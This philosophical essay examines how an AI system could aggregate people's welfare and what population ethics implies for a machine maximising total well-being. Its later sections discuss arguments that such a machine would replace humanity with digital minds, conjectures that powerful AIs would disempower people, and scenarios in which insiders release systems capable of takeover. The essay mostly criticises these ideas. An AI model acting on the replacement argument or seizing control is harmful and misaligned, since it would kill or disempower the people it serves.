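An alternative to maximising the total is to raise the score of whoever is worst off. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 proposal, does this for chatbots by sorting raters into groups, fitting a reward model for each group, and training the chatbot to raise the lowest group score.

In the 60/40 case, the rule has the odd result that the model should toss a coin, if we measure each group's welfare against a coin toss. Any model that gives A or B more than half the time makes the group that prefers the other option worse off than the coin would, so tossing the coin is best for the worst-off group. The result would be the same if the majority were 99% of the population, since the rule ignores how many people are in each group.

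As a compromise, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising the sum without letting anyone fall below a floor. Always giving B leaves the majority 1 unit worse off than a coin toss would. If the floor is half a unit below the coin toss, the model has to give A 25% of the time. Relative to the coin toss, the majority then loses 0.5, the minority gains 1, and the average gain is 0.1 instead of 0.2. They prove that such a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight in the sum to the people it protects. If the designer sets the highest floor that can be guaranteed to everyone, the result is also one of the best possible for the worst-off person.

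In a test on the preferences of 2,387 people over answers from language models, the utilitarian optimum, standard RLHF and letting a randomly chosen person decide each left some people worse off than random answers would have. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences.

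The worst-off rule doesn't require us to compare gains, but it does require us to compare levels. It ranked holiday Y above X for Ann and Ben, but if we double Ben's figures, the lower level is 16 in X and 10 in Y, so X now ranks higher. The same doubling changed the option with the higher sum from X to Y. So if we don't know how Ben's scale relates to Ann's, protecting the worst-off is no safer than adding.

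A floor can avoid this difficulty if the designer sets it relative to each person's range, for example by letting nobody lose more than 5% of the most they could have gained. Rescaling Ben's utilities doesn't move that floor, but it still affects the sum that the machine maximises above the floor.

### Multiplying instead of adding

The Nash product, which multiplies people's gains over a benchmark, doesn't require a common unit. It also strongly favours balanced results. Suppose one plan gives two people gains of 1 and 100, and another gives them 10 and 11. The sums are 101 and 21, but the products are 100 and 110, so the Nash rule picks the balanced plan. That choice loses 80 units of total well-being, but the total is meaningful only if the two people's units are comparable.

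Many people seem to find this kind of compromise attractive. In 2024 Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine asked people to judge compromises between groups that valued different things, and the participants strongly preferred those chosen by maximising the Nash product to those chosen by maximising the sum. This is a good reason to consider the product for a machine that has to settle disputes, because people are more likely to accept its decisions. The result is weaker evidence about well-being, since a compromise can seem fair to outsiders and still leave people with less in total.

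Maximising the product can also leave someone worse off when the available options improve. Suppose two households share a grid that can take 7.5 kilowatts from each, or 10 from either one alone, or any mixture of these. The Nash rule gives them 7.5 each. An upgrade then lets the grid take 10 from one household together with 7 from the other, as well as everything it could take before. The Nash rule now gives them 10 and 7, so one household loses half a kilowatt. Giving each household the same fraction of its best possible output would instead raise both to about 7.7. Matt and colleagues reject the Nash product for this reason, because households that might lose from an upgrade would have less reason to invest.

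The Nash rule avoids comparing people's feelings but still depends on the benchmark, and a chatbot has no obvious one. If the benchmark is a coin toss between A and B, no alternative makes both groups in the 60/40 case better off, so the Nash rule can't recommend a change. If the benchmark is what the chatbot says now, the rule protects people who are happy with the present model.

### Agreeing on norms

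In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI systems should aim at combined preferences at all. They propose aligning each system with norms suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. We already expect people to follow similar norms in their jobs. A good librarian helps whoever is at the desk, keeps their borrowing private and doesn't push her own politics, without calculating which book would most increase the town's total satisfaction.

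This works well in the 60/40 case if A and B are styles of answer, such as brief and detailed. The two groups could agree that the chatbot should ask each user which style they want. Nobody would have to compare the majority's 2 with the minority's 4, because the groups conflict only if everyone gets the same style.

Some decisions can't be divided up like that. Two patients can't both have the same kidney, and a norm such as "treat the sicker patient first" requires someone to judge who is sicker. Doctors already make such judgements, which are much easier than putting both lives on an exact scale. If two norms conflict, as when the sicker patient is also less likely to survive the operation, the machine needs a further norm or a way to weigh the two.

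Negotiation also replaces the question of whose well-being counts for how much with the questions of who takes part and what happens if talks fail. Young children and animals can't negotiate, so someone has to speak for them. A company that can release its product without anyone's agreement will get norms closer to the ones it wants, just as Ann got the holiday she preferred once she could go away on her own.

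## Could the sum favour replacing the people who now exist?

Harsanyi's theorem and the methods that combine raters' preferences both assume a fixed group of people. But a machine whose decisions affect who is born can change n, the number of people in the sum. It can raise the total by bringing new people into existence as well as by improving the lives of those already here.

### Total and average

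The total view ranks populations by the sum of their well-being, and the average view divides that sum by the number of people. The two views always agree when n is fixed, but they can disagree when it varies:

| Population | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| 1 trillion people at 1 | 1,000 billion | 1 |

A score of 0 stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so a life at 1 is barely worth living. The total view ranks the second population higher. Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the claim that, however happy a population is, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, accept it. They can point out that nobody can really imagine a trillion people, and that a life at 1 is by definition worth having.

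Whether a machine that maximised the total would create the second population depends on the resources each life takes. Suppose the machine has 400 billion units of resources, and a life at 80 takes 40 units. If a life at 1 takes 0.4 units, the machine can support either population in the table and will create the trillion. If a life at 1 takes 0.6 units, it can support only about 667 billion such lives, so it will create the happy 10 billion instead.

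The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion but has problems that are at least as bad. Suppose we could add either 10 billion people at 70 or 100 million in torment at –100 to the 10 billion people at 80. Adding the happy people would lower the average to 75, while adding the tormented people would lower it only to about 78.2, so on the average view it would be better to add the tormented people. Parfit also noted that, on this view, whether we should have children depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because if they were happy enough, any children we have now will lower the average over all of history.

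### Four conditions that can't all hold

Philosophers looking for a better ranking have proved that some attractive combinations of conditions are impossible. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes a simple theorem of this kind by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It has four conditions:

- **Quality:** there is at least one equal population with very high well-being that is at least as good as any population with very low positive well-being.
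- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make an outcome worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** for any well-off group and any two lower levels of well-being, we can add enough people at the bottom level that it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

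Suppose population A below is the one that meets the quality condition, and that 990 billion people are enough for inequality aversion.

| Population | Well-being |
|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 80 |
| B | 10 billion people at 81 and 990 billion at 1 |
| C | 1 trillion people at 2 |
| D | 1 trillion people at 3 |

Dominance addition implies that B is at least as good as A. Inequality aversion implies that C is at least as good as B, and egalitarian dominance implies that D is better than C, so D is better than A. This contradicts the quality condition, which implies that A is at least as good as D because everyone in D has very low well-being. The total view violates the quality condition. The average view violates dominance addition, because average well-being falls from 80 in A to 1.8 in B.

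### Should a powerful machine have an exact objective?

Eckersley concludes that a machine making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a single exact utility function. Any function that ranks every population must break at least one of the conditions, and people don't agree on which to give up. He thinks settling the matter in code would be irresponsible. His argument also applies to existing tools, such as one that allocates doctors' time by quality-adjusted life years, the measure Britain's health service uses. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still one complete ranking.

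Eckersley would leave some comparisons open. In one version, the machine treats certain pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank. At least two comparisons have to be open, because if the machine were unsure only about A and D, the other three comparisons would still imply that D is better.

In the other version, the machine gives each complete ranking a probability of being correct. Every ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities that the correct ranking breaks each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of n comparisons, at least one must be 1/n or more.

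A utilitarian can reply that the theorem shows only that we must give up one of four convictions. If she has good reasons to reject the quality condition, she should build the total view into the machine. This is a fair answer from someone confident of the total view, but disagreement among people who have studied the question is a reason to be less confident.

A more practical objection is that the machine still has to act. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, but Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Assigning probabilities to the rankings also achieves little if the machine then puts them on a common scale and maximises expected value, because that produces a single exact objective again. The proposal needs a more cautious rule, such as asking for supervision unless the best option beats the others by a set margin.

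Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that machines with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture seems doubtful, because a machine unsure whether to maximise total or average well-being may still be sure that controlling more resources would help with either.

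### The replacement argument

Nothing in the sum requires the new people to be human. The argument for replacing humanity has three premises:

1. One outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, whoever has it.
2. Beings of some other kind could get more well-being than humans from the same resources.
3. Resources are limited, so whatever humans use is unavailable to those beings.

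The best outcome therefore gives those beings everything, and a machine that maximises the sum will try to bring it about. (Someone who thinks life itself is the source of value will reject the first premise.)

In 1974 Nozick described a being of this kind, the "utility monster", which gains so much from whatever it receives that total well-being is highest when it gets everything and humanity gets nothing. He thought even the possibility of such a being was an embarrassment for utilitarianism. Utilitarians could answer that no such being exists and that our intuitions about it are unreliable.

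The first half of that answer may not hold for much longer. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider conscious computer programs with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is better than any human at turning resources into its own well-being. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* adds that such minds could far outnumber humans, because people could create them much faster.

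*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the original paper treats these two points as one. The objection is fair, because a mind that gets no more well-being from its resources than a human does isn't a utility monster, however many copies there are. A trillion such minds could still outweigh humanity, but only because of their number, as a trillion other humans could.

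Suppose the resources that support one human at 80 could support ten digital minds at 8,000 each. We can then compare 10 billion humans with the 100 billion minds that could replace them:

| View | Humans | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 billion | 800,000 billion |
| Average | 80 | 8,000 |
| Prioritarian (adding square roots) | 89 billion | 8,944 billion |
| Critical-level (subtracting 5 per life) | 750 billion | 799,500 billion |

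The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from each life before adding. It avoids the repugnant conclusion, since each of the trillion lives at 1 then counts as –4, but it also implies that adding one person in torment at –300 is better than adding 100 people at 1. All four views still favour replacing humanity, because each treats exchanging one human for ten digital minds as an improvement, and repeating the exchange 10 billion times leaves no humans. Raising the critical level above 8,880 would block this, because ten digital minds would then lower the total by more than one human does. But every human life would also greatly lower the total, so an empty world would be better than ours.

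The philosopher Simon Knutsson has objected that traditional utilitarianism would approve of killing everyone and replacing them even if the sum of well-being ended up only slightly higher.

### The size of the future

In practice, many utilitarians consider preventing human extinction the most important task because so many people could live in the future. One estimate used by longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, is that the universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ people. Reducing the chance of losing that future by one in a billion billion would then be worth 10⁴⁰ lives. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should prioritise reducing existential risk (the risk of losing nearly all future value) above everything else.

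An asteroid that killed everyone would destroy that future, but a takeover by AI might not. Some contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many utilitarians write, argue that if AI systems replaced us and built a flourishing civilisation, most of the value would survive. They think the usual case for delaying AI therefore depends on a preference for our own species. The longtermists' estimate illustrates their point, because its 10⁵⁸ people would live in computer simulations, and humans matter in the calculation mainly because they might create those people.

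One reply is that an AI civilisation might contain very little well-being, because the machines might not be conscious or might pursue goals unrelated to anyone's happiness. *What's the argument for why an AI future will create lots of value by total utilitarian lights?* points out that some humans are utilitarians and might deliberately fill the universe with happy minds, and asks why AIs would do the same. The counterargument is that we know too little to assume an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one.

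Uncertainty about whether the new minds would feel anything doesn't protect us by itself. Suppose keeping humanity is worth 1, and replacing us is worth 1,000 if the new minds are happy and 0 if they feel nothing. Replacing us then has the higher expected value if the chance that they are happy is above 1 in 1,000.

The utilitarian case for survival is much stronger if the new minds might suffer and we can find out before deciding. Suppose keeping us is worth 1, and replacing us is equally likely to be worth 1,000 or –1,000. Replacing us now has an expected value of 0, while finding out first and then choosing has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1, or 500.5. This is a good reason to keep humanity alive, but only until we find out, because nearly all of the 500.5 comes from the case in which we learn that the minds are happy and let them replace us.

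Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. If those resources are cosmic in scale, humans could live very well on their share. The reasons for the compromise include guarding against moral error and respecting other people's moral views. These are good reasons, but they don't follow from maximising total well-being, since the last 0.01% would also produce more well-being if the digital minds had it.

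### The dispute about AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay published in AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the ETHICS dataset, argues that utilitarians have great influence in AI companies and might act on the replacement argument, risking human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in control of society, and says that utilitarians who thought this would deprive future AIs of too much well-being might release a system capable of taking over. He suggests that the government might eventually block the influence of these "insider threats".

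Hendrycks is right about what the total view implies if his assumptions about AI well-being are true, but he has much less evidence about what employees believe. His only figures are Andrew Critch's personal estimates. Critch thinks about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AIs will be morally superior, and about 5% because they believe AIs will be fitter to survive.

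Hendrycks cites no survey, and someone who expects AIs to be morally superior need not be a utilitarian. Most of his other evidence is that senior staff have personal and professional ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. These ties don't show that anyone holds the total view, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

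He also accuses Shulman and Bostrom of renaming the utility monster to make it more palatable. Shulman and Bostrom did write of digital "utility monsters" in the abstract of an early draft. They had removed the phrase from that sentence by a later draft, but the change doesn't reveal their motive.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is a better example for Hendrycks. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, but Hendrycks leaves out the conditions. There must first be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, they must have made good decisions when less was at stake, and they must be willing to revise their values. Humans might also keep the resources nearest to them.

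Even so, the essay gives some support to Hendrycks's worry. Bentham's Bulldog considers it a drawback of human control that people would probably refuse to bring about the repugnant conclusion even if they learned they ought to. Many readers will see that refusal as a reason to favour human control.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes an Axios report in which unnamed sources said that many people at Anthropic think humans should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI and that he doesn't believe humans should surrender their free will to it. Even if the report is accurate, letting AI make some decisions is very different from accepting human extinction.

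*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended Hendrycks's essay as a well-informed criticism that effective altruists should be ready to answer. Some commenters replied that effective altruists are almost obsessed with preventing extinction, and that a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't maximise anyone's well-being. One objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, as a slave owner might have done.

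This is a good reply to anyone who treats discomfort as a refutation. But impartiality required slave owners to count the interests of people who already existed and whom they were harming. The replacement argument would require existing people to die so that others can exist, and someone can accept the first requirement without accepting the second.

Hendrycks would replace utilitarianism with eigenism, the view that each individual should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. This would lead most humans to put humans first. But a machine's closest connections might be to copies of itself, so eigenism protects us only if the machine weighs others by their connection to us rather than to itself.

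Humanity could also lose control through market competition, even if no one acts on utilitarian grounds. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving its author's own views, describes how this could happen. If companies that remove humans from decisions outperform the rest, owners and managers everywhere will have a strong incentive to do the same.

### What would protect the people alive now?

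The most direct way to resist the replacement argument is to deny that creating happy beings makes the world better. On strong person-affecting views, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone, and coming into existence doesn't make anyone better off than if they had never existed. Supporters favour making existing people happier but are neutral about creating new happy people. On these views, replacing 10 billion humans with digital minds would harm 10 billion people and benefit nobody, however happy the digital minds would be.

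This protects present people from beings who don't exist yet. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that people who deny that adding happy beings is good will judge the creation of digital minds by whether it benefits those who already exist. But if someone creates the minds anyway, they too exist and can be made better off. If the machine then adds up everyone's gains and losses, the problem of Nozick's monster returns.

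Strong person-affecting views also have trouble with ordinary policies. Suppose a country can either conserve its environment or exploit it, and different people will be born in each case. If it exploits the environment, future people will have poor lives that are still worth living. Exploitation is worse for none of them, because they would not otherwise have existed. Weaker versions avoid this problem by treating harm to particular people as one consideration among several, but a total of 800,000 billion might then outweigh that harm.

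Caring only about present people can even favour risking humanity's survival. A calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum assumes that AI could prevent deaths from ageing and disease, so 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die because of a ten-year pause. If the pause cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, people alive now would lose more than they gained. But the calculation assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented all 68 million deaths a year, starting in the first year. A critic on the forum also expected each year of delay to reduce the risk by more than one percentage point.

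In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate AIs but want another kind of replacement, in which they merge with machines and become "posthumans" themselves. Whether a happy posthuman used to be one of us makes no difference on the total view, but it matters a great deal on a person-affecting view, and we would then have to know whether someone who uploads her mind to a computer survives.

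A theory called group prioritarianism protects humanity as a group. It applies the square root to each group's total well-being instead of to each individual's. If digital minds get 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, the machine maximises

√(1000y) + √x

where x is humanity's share of resources and y is the digital minds' share. The best share for humanity is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the minds are 10,000 times as efficient, it is about 0.01%, the figure in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. With logarithms instead of square roots, each group gets half. A designer would need a reason to choose one formula over the other.

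Humanity gets some share under either formula, however efficient the digital minds become, but that share may be too small to support everyone now alive. If the resources to be divided are those that now support 8 billion humans, 0.1% would support about 8 million.

The theory also needs a definition of a group. If all conscious beings form one group, it ranks outcomes just as the total view does, and if each individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. It doesn't favour creating the minds in the first place, because it holds that populations containing different groups can't be compared, so adding a new group is never an improvement. But this also implies that oppressing some people until they form a new group doesn't make the world worse.

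A right not to be killed protects present people more directly. The machine may raise the sum only in ways that don't kill anyone without their consent, however efficient digital minds are. Russell needed a constraint like this to guarantee that a victim's right to life would prevail "every time". The designer still has to decide how much risk of death violates the right, since even building a road will probably kill someone.

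Such a right protects individuals in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that humanity will continue. A machine could respect it while persuading people to have no children and, as those people died, transferring their resources to digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog recommends giving digital minds economic and political rights, and expects that they would eventually make nearly all decisions because of their numbers. Under that arrangement, everyone alive today could live out their life in safety, while later generations of humans had only what the digital majority chose to leave them.

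## Does value rest on survival?

Some critics would reject the argument for replacing humanity at its first premise, because they think value rests on survival and not on well-being. They may mean that:

- only the living can fare well or badly;
- nobody can value anything unless someone is alive;
- things are good because they keep living beings alive, and only so far as they do;
- our values exist because they helped our ancestors survive.

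A utilitarian can accept all of these claims except the one that things are good because they keep living beings alive. The others are about what well-being and valuing depend on, or how they came about. Arguments that value rests on survival often start from one of these others and end with the claim a utilitarian cannot accept.

### Only the living can fare well

Well-being always belongs to someone, and a person who has died or never existed isn't there to have any. So there is no well-being unless somebody is alive.

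This claim is nearly true. A possible exception is a conscious computer program, which, if one is possible, might fare well without being alive in the biological sense. Lee avoids this exception in *The Neutrality of Life* by counting anything that can do well or badly as having a life. That makes the claim true by definition, but it no longer has much to do with organisms.

If total well-being is the objective, survival is as valuable as whatever it makes possible. Surviving is worth 120 to Ben if he would live another 20 years at an average well-being of 6 a year, and –8 if he would live one more year at –8. Survival therefore has only instrumental value, although dying would usually be the worst thing that could happen to him, because he would lose everything else with his life.

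A defender of survival can object that life isn't a means in the way that money is. Ben spends money before he gets his dinner, whereas he is alive while he eats it, so being alive looks like part of the good thing. But part of a good thing need not be good on its own. Flour is part of a good cake, but it isn't good to eat by itself. To tell whether life is good on its own, we have to consider lives that contain nothing else of value.

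### A world with nobody to value it

Immanuel Kant told people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. The philosopher Hans Jonas pointed out that this assumes there are people, and concluded that an earlier imperative must come first, which is that humanity must exist. Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, take up this idea and propose five values for AI systems, each of which they consider necessary for humanity to continue:

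- Survival, which requires food, shelter and protection from disasters.
- Sustainable intergenerational existence, because people die and others have to replace them.
- Society, because nobody can raise themselves from birth or make everything they need.
- Education, because humans have few detailed instincts and must learn how to live.
- Truth, because people who are wrong about which plants are poisonous don't last long.

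These values apply to groups, so they allow someone to die in a war to protect others, and they don't require everyone to have children. But a powerful AI system could affect the whole species, so Hou and Green want it to respect all five values. They would also use the list to define vaguer aims more precisely. A "harmless" model, for example, would be one that doesn't threaten any of the five.

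They defend the list by trying to show that rejecting any of it is absurd. For survival, the argument is:

1. Humans are the only known organisms that can make moral evaluations.
2. If humans died out, nobody would value anything.
3. Someone who values human extinction therefore values a world without valuing.
4. This is "valuing non-valuing, a contradiction".

The last step is mistaken. The members of a chess club can vote to dissolve it, even though they can never vote as members again. A tired person can want dreamless sleep, in which she will want nothing. In the same way, someone can now value a future in which nobody values anything. She would contradict herself only if she also wanted to be there to appreciate it.

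Suppose someone who wants to maximise total well-being expects every future life to have a well-being score of –100. She may then prefer an empty world, where the total is 0. Most people find this preference repellent, and her prediction is probably false, but her position is consistent. The natural way to argue with her is to show that future lives are likely to be good, which is an argument about well-being.

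Hou and Green could reply that caring about something usually includes wanting someone to care about it later. A woman who spends her life restoring a cathedral hopes that others will look after it when she is gone. This gives most of us a reason to want humanity to continue, but it depends on what we already value. Someone who cares mainly about gorillas might think gorillas would do better without us.

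The argument also doesn't establish that people must value survival, even if we grant that nobody can consistently value extinction. Someone may not mind whether there are people in a thousand years, and so value neither survival nor extinction.

The argument also doesn't favour humans over other beings that can value things. If digital minds could make moral evaluations, valuing would continue after they replaced us. Hou and Green say that the possibility of conscious AI shouldn't undercut human moral value, and they call their view a species-ethic. They may hold that view, but they need a basis for it other than the supposed contradiction.

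The larger difficulty is that survival can be necessary for valuing without being the ground of value. Valuing requires living valuers, but it also requires water, and water isn't what makes friendship good. Once a necessary condition is met, having more of it need not add anything. If 10,000 people were enough to keep humanity going, valuing would be as secure with 10,000 people as with 8 billion, and the argument would give no reason to prefer either number or to care how those people lived.

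Hou and Green add that survival must come before flourishing. It does come first in time, because the dead can't flourish, but it doesn't follow that even the smallest gain in survival matters more than any gain in flourishing. People don't live as if it did, since they accept a small risk of dying on the road to get to a concert.

The list is still useful, because an AI system that destroyed food supplies or made it impossible to find out what was true would endanger almost everything people care about. But hedonists and desire theorists would want to prevent this too, so someone can accept the list without believing that value comes from survival.

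### Rand's robot

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand tried to supply the missing step by arguing that the concept of value makes no sense apart from life. Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, sets out her reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A value is something that someone acts to gain or keep.
2. Nothing can be a value for a being unless success or failure makes a difference to it.
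3. The most basic difference is between existing and not existing, and only living things face it. Matter changes its form but doesn't cease to exist.
4. A living thing has to act to stay in existence.
5. Its own life is therefore its ultimate value, and other things are good for it so far as they support its life.

Rand asked her readers to imagine an immortal robot that nothing could damage or change. She argued that it would have nothing to gain or lose, so it could have no values.

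She is probably right about this robot, but it can't be affected by anything, as well as being unable to die. Suppose instead that it can't die but can get toothache. It then has a stronger reason than we do to have it treated, since its toothache could last for ever. So the example suggests that values require a being for whom things can go better or worse, but not necessarily one that can die.

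Moen accepts that life makes values possible, that living things must pursue values to stay alive, and that things are valuable only to living agents. He denies that these claims make life the ultimate value. All particular values are found in life and none in death, which shows only that values presuppose life. He also quotes the philosopher Darryl Wright, who observes that facing an alternative usually raises the question of what to choose without answering it.

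Nozick had made a similar criticism in 1971. He argued that we must be alive to have values, but it doesn't follow that being alive is itself a value. The inference assumes that whatever a good thing requires is also good, which is false. Recovering from an illness is good and requires having been ill, but that doesn't make it good to be ill.

Rand held that ethics depends on a choice to live. If someone doesn't make this choice, she wrote, "nature will take its course". This is awkward for a theory that claims to be objective, because a suicide bomber who has chosen death would seem to have no obligations.

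Rand's associate Nathaniel Branden replied that anyone who acts must value life, since acting requires being alive, and so can't reject life as the standard without contradiction. Moen answers that acting only requires someone to value life to some extent. A hedonist values it a great deal, because the dead have no pleasures, but values pleasure more. Refusing to make life the ultimate value also doesn't amount to choosing death. If it did, a hedonist could accuse Rand of choosing pain because she doesn't make pleasure the ultimate value.

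Another defender, Irfan Khawaja, compares the choice to live with the principle that a statement and its denial can't both be true, which people rely on even when they argue against it. But the parallel is inexact, because a hedonist has to be alive to argue that pleasure is the ultimate value but doesn't have to assume that life is the ultimate value.

Moen himself concludes that happiness is the ultimate purpose of valuing, while life is the right standard for reasoning about what to do. This keeps much of Rand's practical advice but gives up the claim that a utilitarian has to reject.

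### From a rabbit's growth to human friendship

*Well-being is Survival* (Ho 2017), a draft paper, defends the most thorough version of the view that value rests on survival. Ho agrees with philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle that a theory of what benefits humans should fit a theory of what benefits living things in general. But he thinks a living thing benefits only from surviving, while they think it benefits from flourishing as a member of its species.

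He begins with the assumption that it is good for a living thing to grow and sustain itself, and takes five steps from there:

1. The benefit doesn't depend on the norms of a species. If a rabbit grew wings that helped it find food, the wings would be good for it, although normal rabbits have none.
2. Growing a particular part is only a means. A second heart would be good for the rabbit because it would pump more blood. What is good in itself is the growth of the rabbit's living mass as a whole.
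3. Activities such as digestion and breathing are also only means. They serve the process by which the living mass sustains itself.
4. Growth is a form of this process. A heart lasts because new cells replace old ones, and it grows when they do so fast enough. We can imagine a living thing that never grows, but not one that doesn't sustain itself.
5. Sustaining itself is what survival is. Survival is more than the least activity that keeps a creature from dying, and it isn't the opposite of flourishing either, because there is no ideal state that a rabbit could reach and not improve on.

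Friendship, art, knowledge and pleasure are then good for us in the way that digestion is, as a means to survival. Ho extends this to consciousness. Daffodils benefit from things without being conscious, he argues, so it is more plausible that consciousness serves survival than the reverse. If a daffodil became able to feel pleasure, its survival wouldn't become a mere means to that pleasure. He also argues that whatever is good in itself for a living thing must happen inside it. A friend is outside Carla, so the friend can only cause a benefit in her.

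The argument about species is convincing, since we call the wings good for the rabbit before we have revised any norms. The starting assumption is the weak point. A hedonist will say that water is good for a daffodil only in the sense that oil is good for an engine, and that neither the daffodil nor the engine has any well-being. Even if we accept the assumption, the daffodil that can feel pleasure shows at most that survival is one benefit among several, as Ho acknowledges. He relies on the comparison with digestion to show that survival is the only one.

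That comparison fails when a good thing comes too late to help anyone survive. Suppose Ana is dying and will live until evening whatever happens. An old friend visits in the afternoon, and they laugh for an hour. If friendship and pleasure benefit her only by promoting her survival, the visit does nothing for her. We would say that it does benefit her, although a meal she has no time to use does her body no good. Requiring that a benefit happen inside her doesn't save the comparison either, because her enjoyment meets that requirement.

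It is also hard to justify stopping at survival when using Ho's method for finding what is good in itself. He asks why a second heart is good for the rabbit, and finds that every answer refers to something further, until he reaches the rabbit's living mass continuing to sustain itself. He has no answer to why that is good for the rabbit, and he takes the explanation to end there. A hedonist can answer that it lets the rabbit enjoy its life, and end the explanation with that enjoyment.

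### If life itself were good

A more modest view is that life is one of several things that are good in themselves. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". A life could then be worth living even if it contained slightly more bad than good. Lee argues that every version of this view has unacceptable results.

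He divides the value of a life into the value of its contents, such as pleasure, knowledge and pain, and the value of life itself. We then have to know how the value of life itself depends on the life's length. Suppose a life lasts 73 years (about the average worldwide), its contents are worth –1 a year, and it is on the edge of being worth living. Life itself must then add 73 to cancel out the –73.

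The simplest rule is that life itself adds the same value every year, here set at 1. An excellent life of 73 years, with contents worth 100 a year, is then worth 7,300 + 73, or 7,373. A life of grey, featureless experience, without any pleasure, desire or knowledge, is worth 1 a year, so it is better than the excellent life if it lasts longer than 7,373 years.

Under another rule, every life starts with the same 73 points, however long it lasts. A one-minute life is then worth living even if its suffering comes to –72. Since 73 years contain about 38 million minutes, that minute is about 38 million times as bad as an average minute of the mildly bad life.

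Lee also considers a compromise in which the value grows with length but levels off:

λ = c × t / (t + n)

Here λ is the value that life itself adds over t years, c is the most it can add, and n is the number of years it takes to add half of that. The mildly bad life stays on the edge of being worth living only if c is 73 + n. The table compares an endless empty life with a good life of 73 years whose contents are worth 1 a year. The last column gives the lowest value that the contents of a one-year life can have before that life stops being worth living.

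| n | Empty endless life | Good life | Worst single year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 146 | –37 |
| 20 | 93 | 146 | –4.4 |
| 73 | 146 | 146 | –2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,073 | 146 | –1.1 |

If n is high, the empty life is better than the good one, and if it is low, a year of terrible suffering is worth living. Lee thinks no value of n in between avoids both problems, and uses 73 to show this.

His argument is very strong against the two simpler rules but weaker against the compromise. A defender can choose 20, which puts the good life well ahead of the empty one. A one-year life about four times as bad as the mildly bad life would then be worth living, and someone who already accepts the mildly bad life might accept that too. But the defender must also accept that 1,000 years at –0.5 would not be worth living, even though that life is longer than the mildly bad one and each year of it is better.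 Life itself would add only about 91, which is too little to offset the –500.

She could instead say that life itself adds value only when it contains good things. Lee replies that the value then comes from the good things, not from life itself. Or she could say that even the smallest pain, such as a pinprick, outweighs the value of life itself, but that would leave little of Nagel's idea.

If survival were the only thing good in itself, an endless, empty life would seem better than any shorter one, however excellent, because a life's contents would count for nothing. Ho avoids this result by denying that anyone literally has a level of well-being. He says a rabbit has no tank inside it that fills with well-being the way a car's tank fills with petrol. But then he can say only figuratively that a long, happy life is better for someone than a short, wretched one.

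### Refusing treatment, dying for others and permanent coma

Carla has advanced cancer. With treatment she would live six more months, most of them sick in hospital. Without it she would have two months at home with her family, and she chooses that. Hedonists and desire theorists can easily explain why this could be better for her. Someone who thinks life is one good among several can say that the four extra months aren't worth the misery.

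Carla's refusal of the treatment is much harder to explain if only survival benefits her. Ho accepts that a dying person can rationally choose a shorter life, or even end their life, to avoid severe pain. He says his theory is about what benefits people, not how they should weigh one thing against another. He adds that human beings can pursue survival only under certain conditions, such as having some pleasure and not too much pain. This explains why a person trying to live to 90 should take holidays, but not what Carla gains by refusing the treatment, since she ends up with less survival and, on his theory, nothing else is good for her in itself.

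Suppose Ana runs into a burning house to save two children, and dies. If her own life is the standard of what is good for her, she made a terrible mistake. A follower of Rand could say that Ana couldn't have lived with herself if she had stayed outside, but this appeals to how well her life would have gone, not whether it would have continued. Hou and Green avoid this problem because they care about the survival of groups, and two children outlive her.

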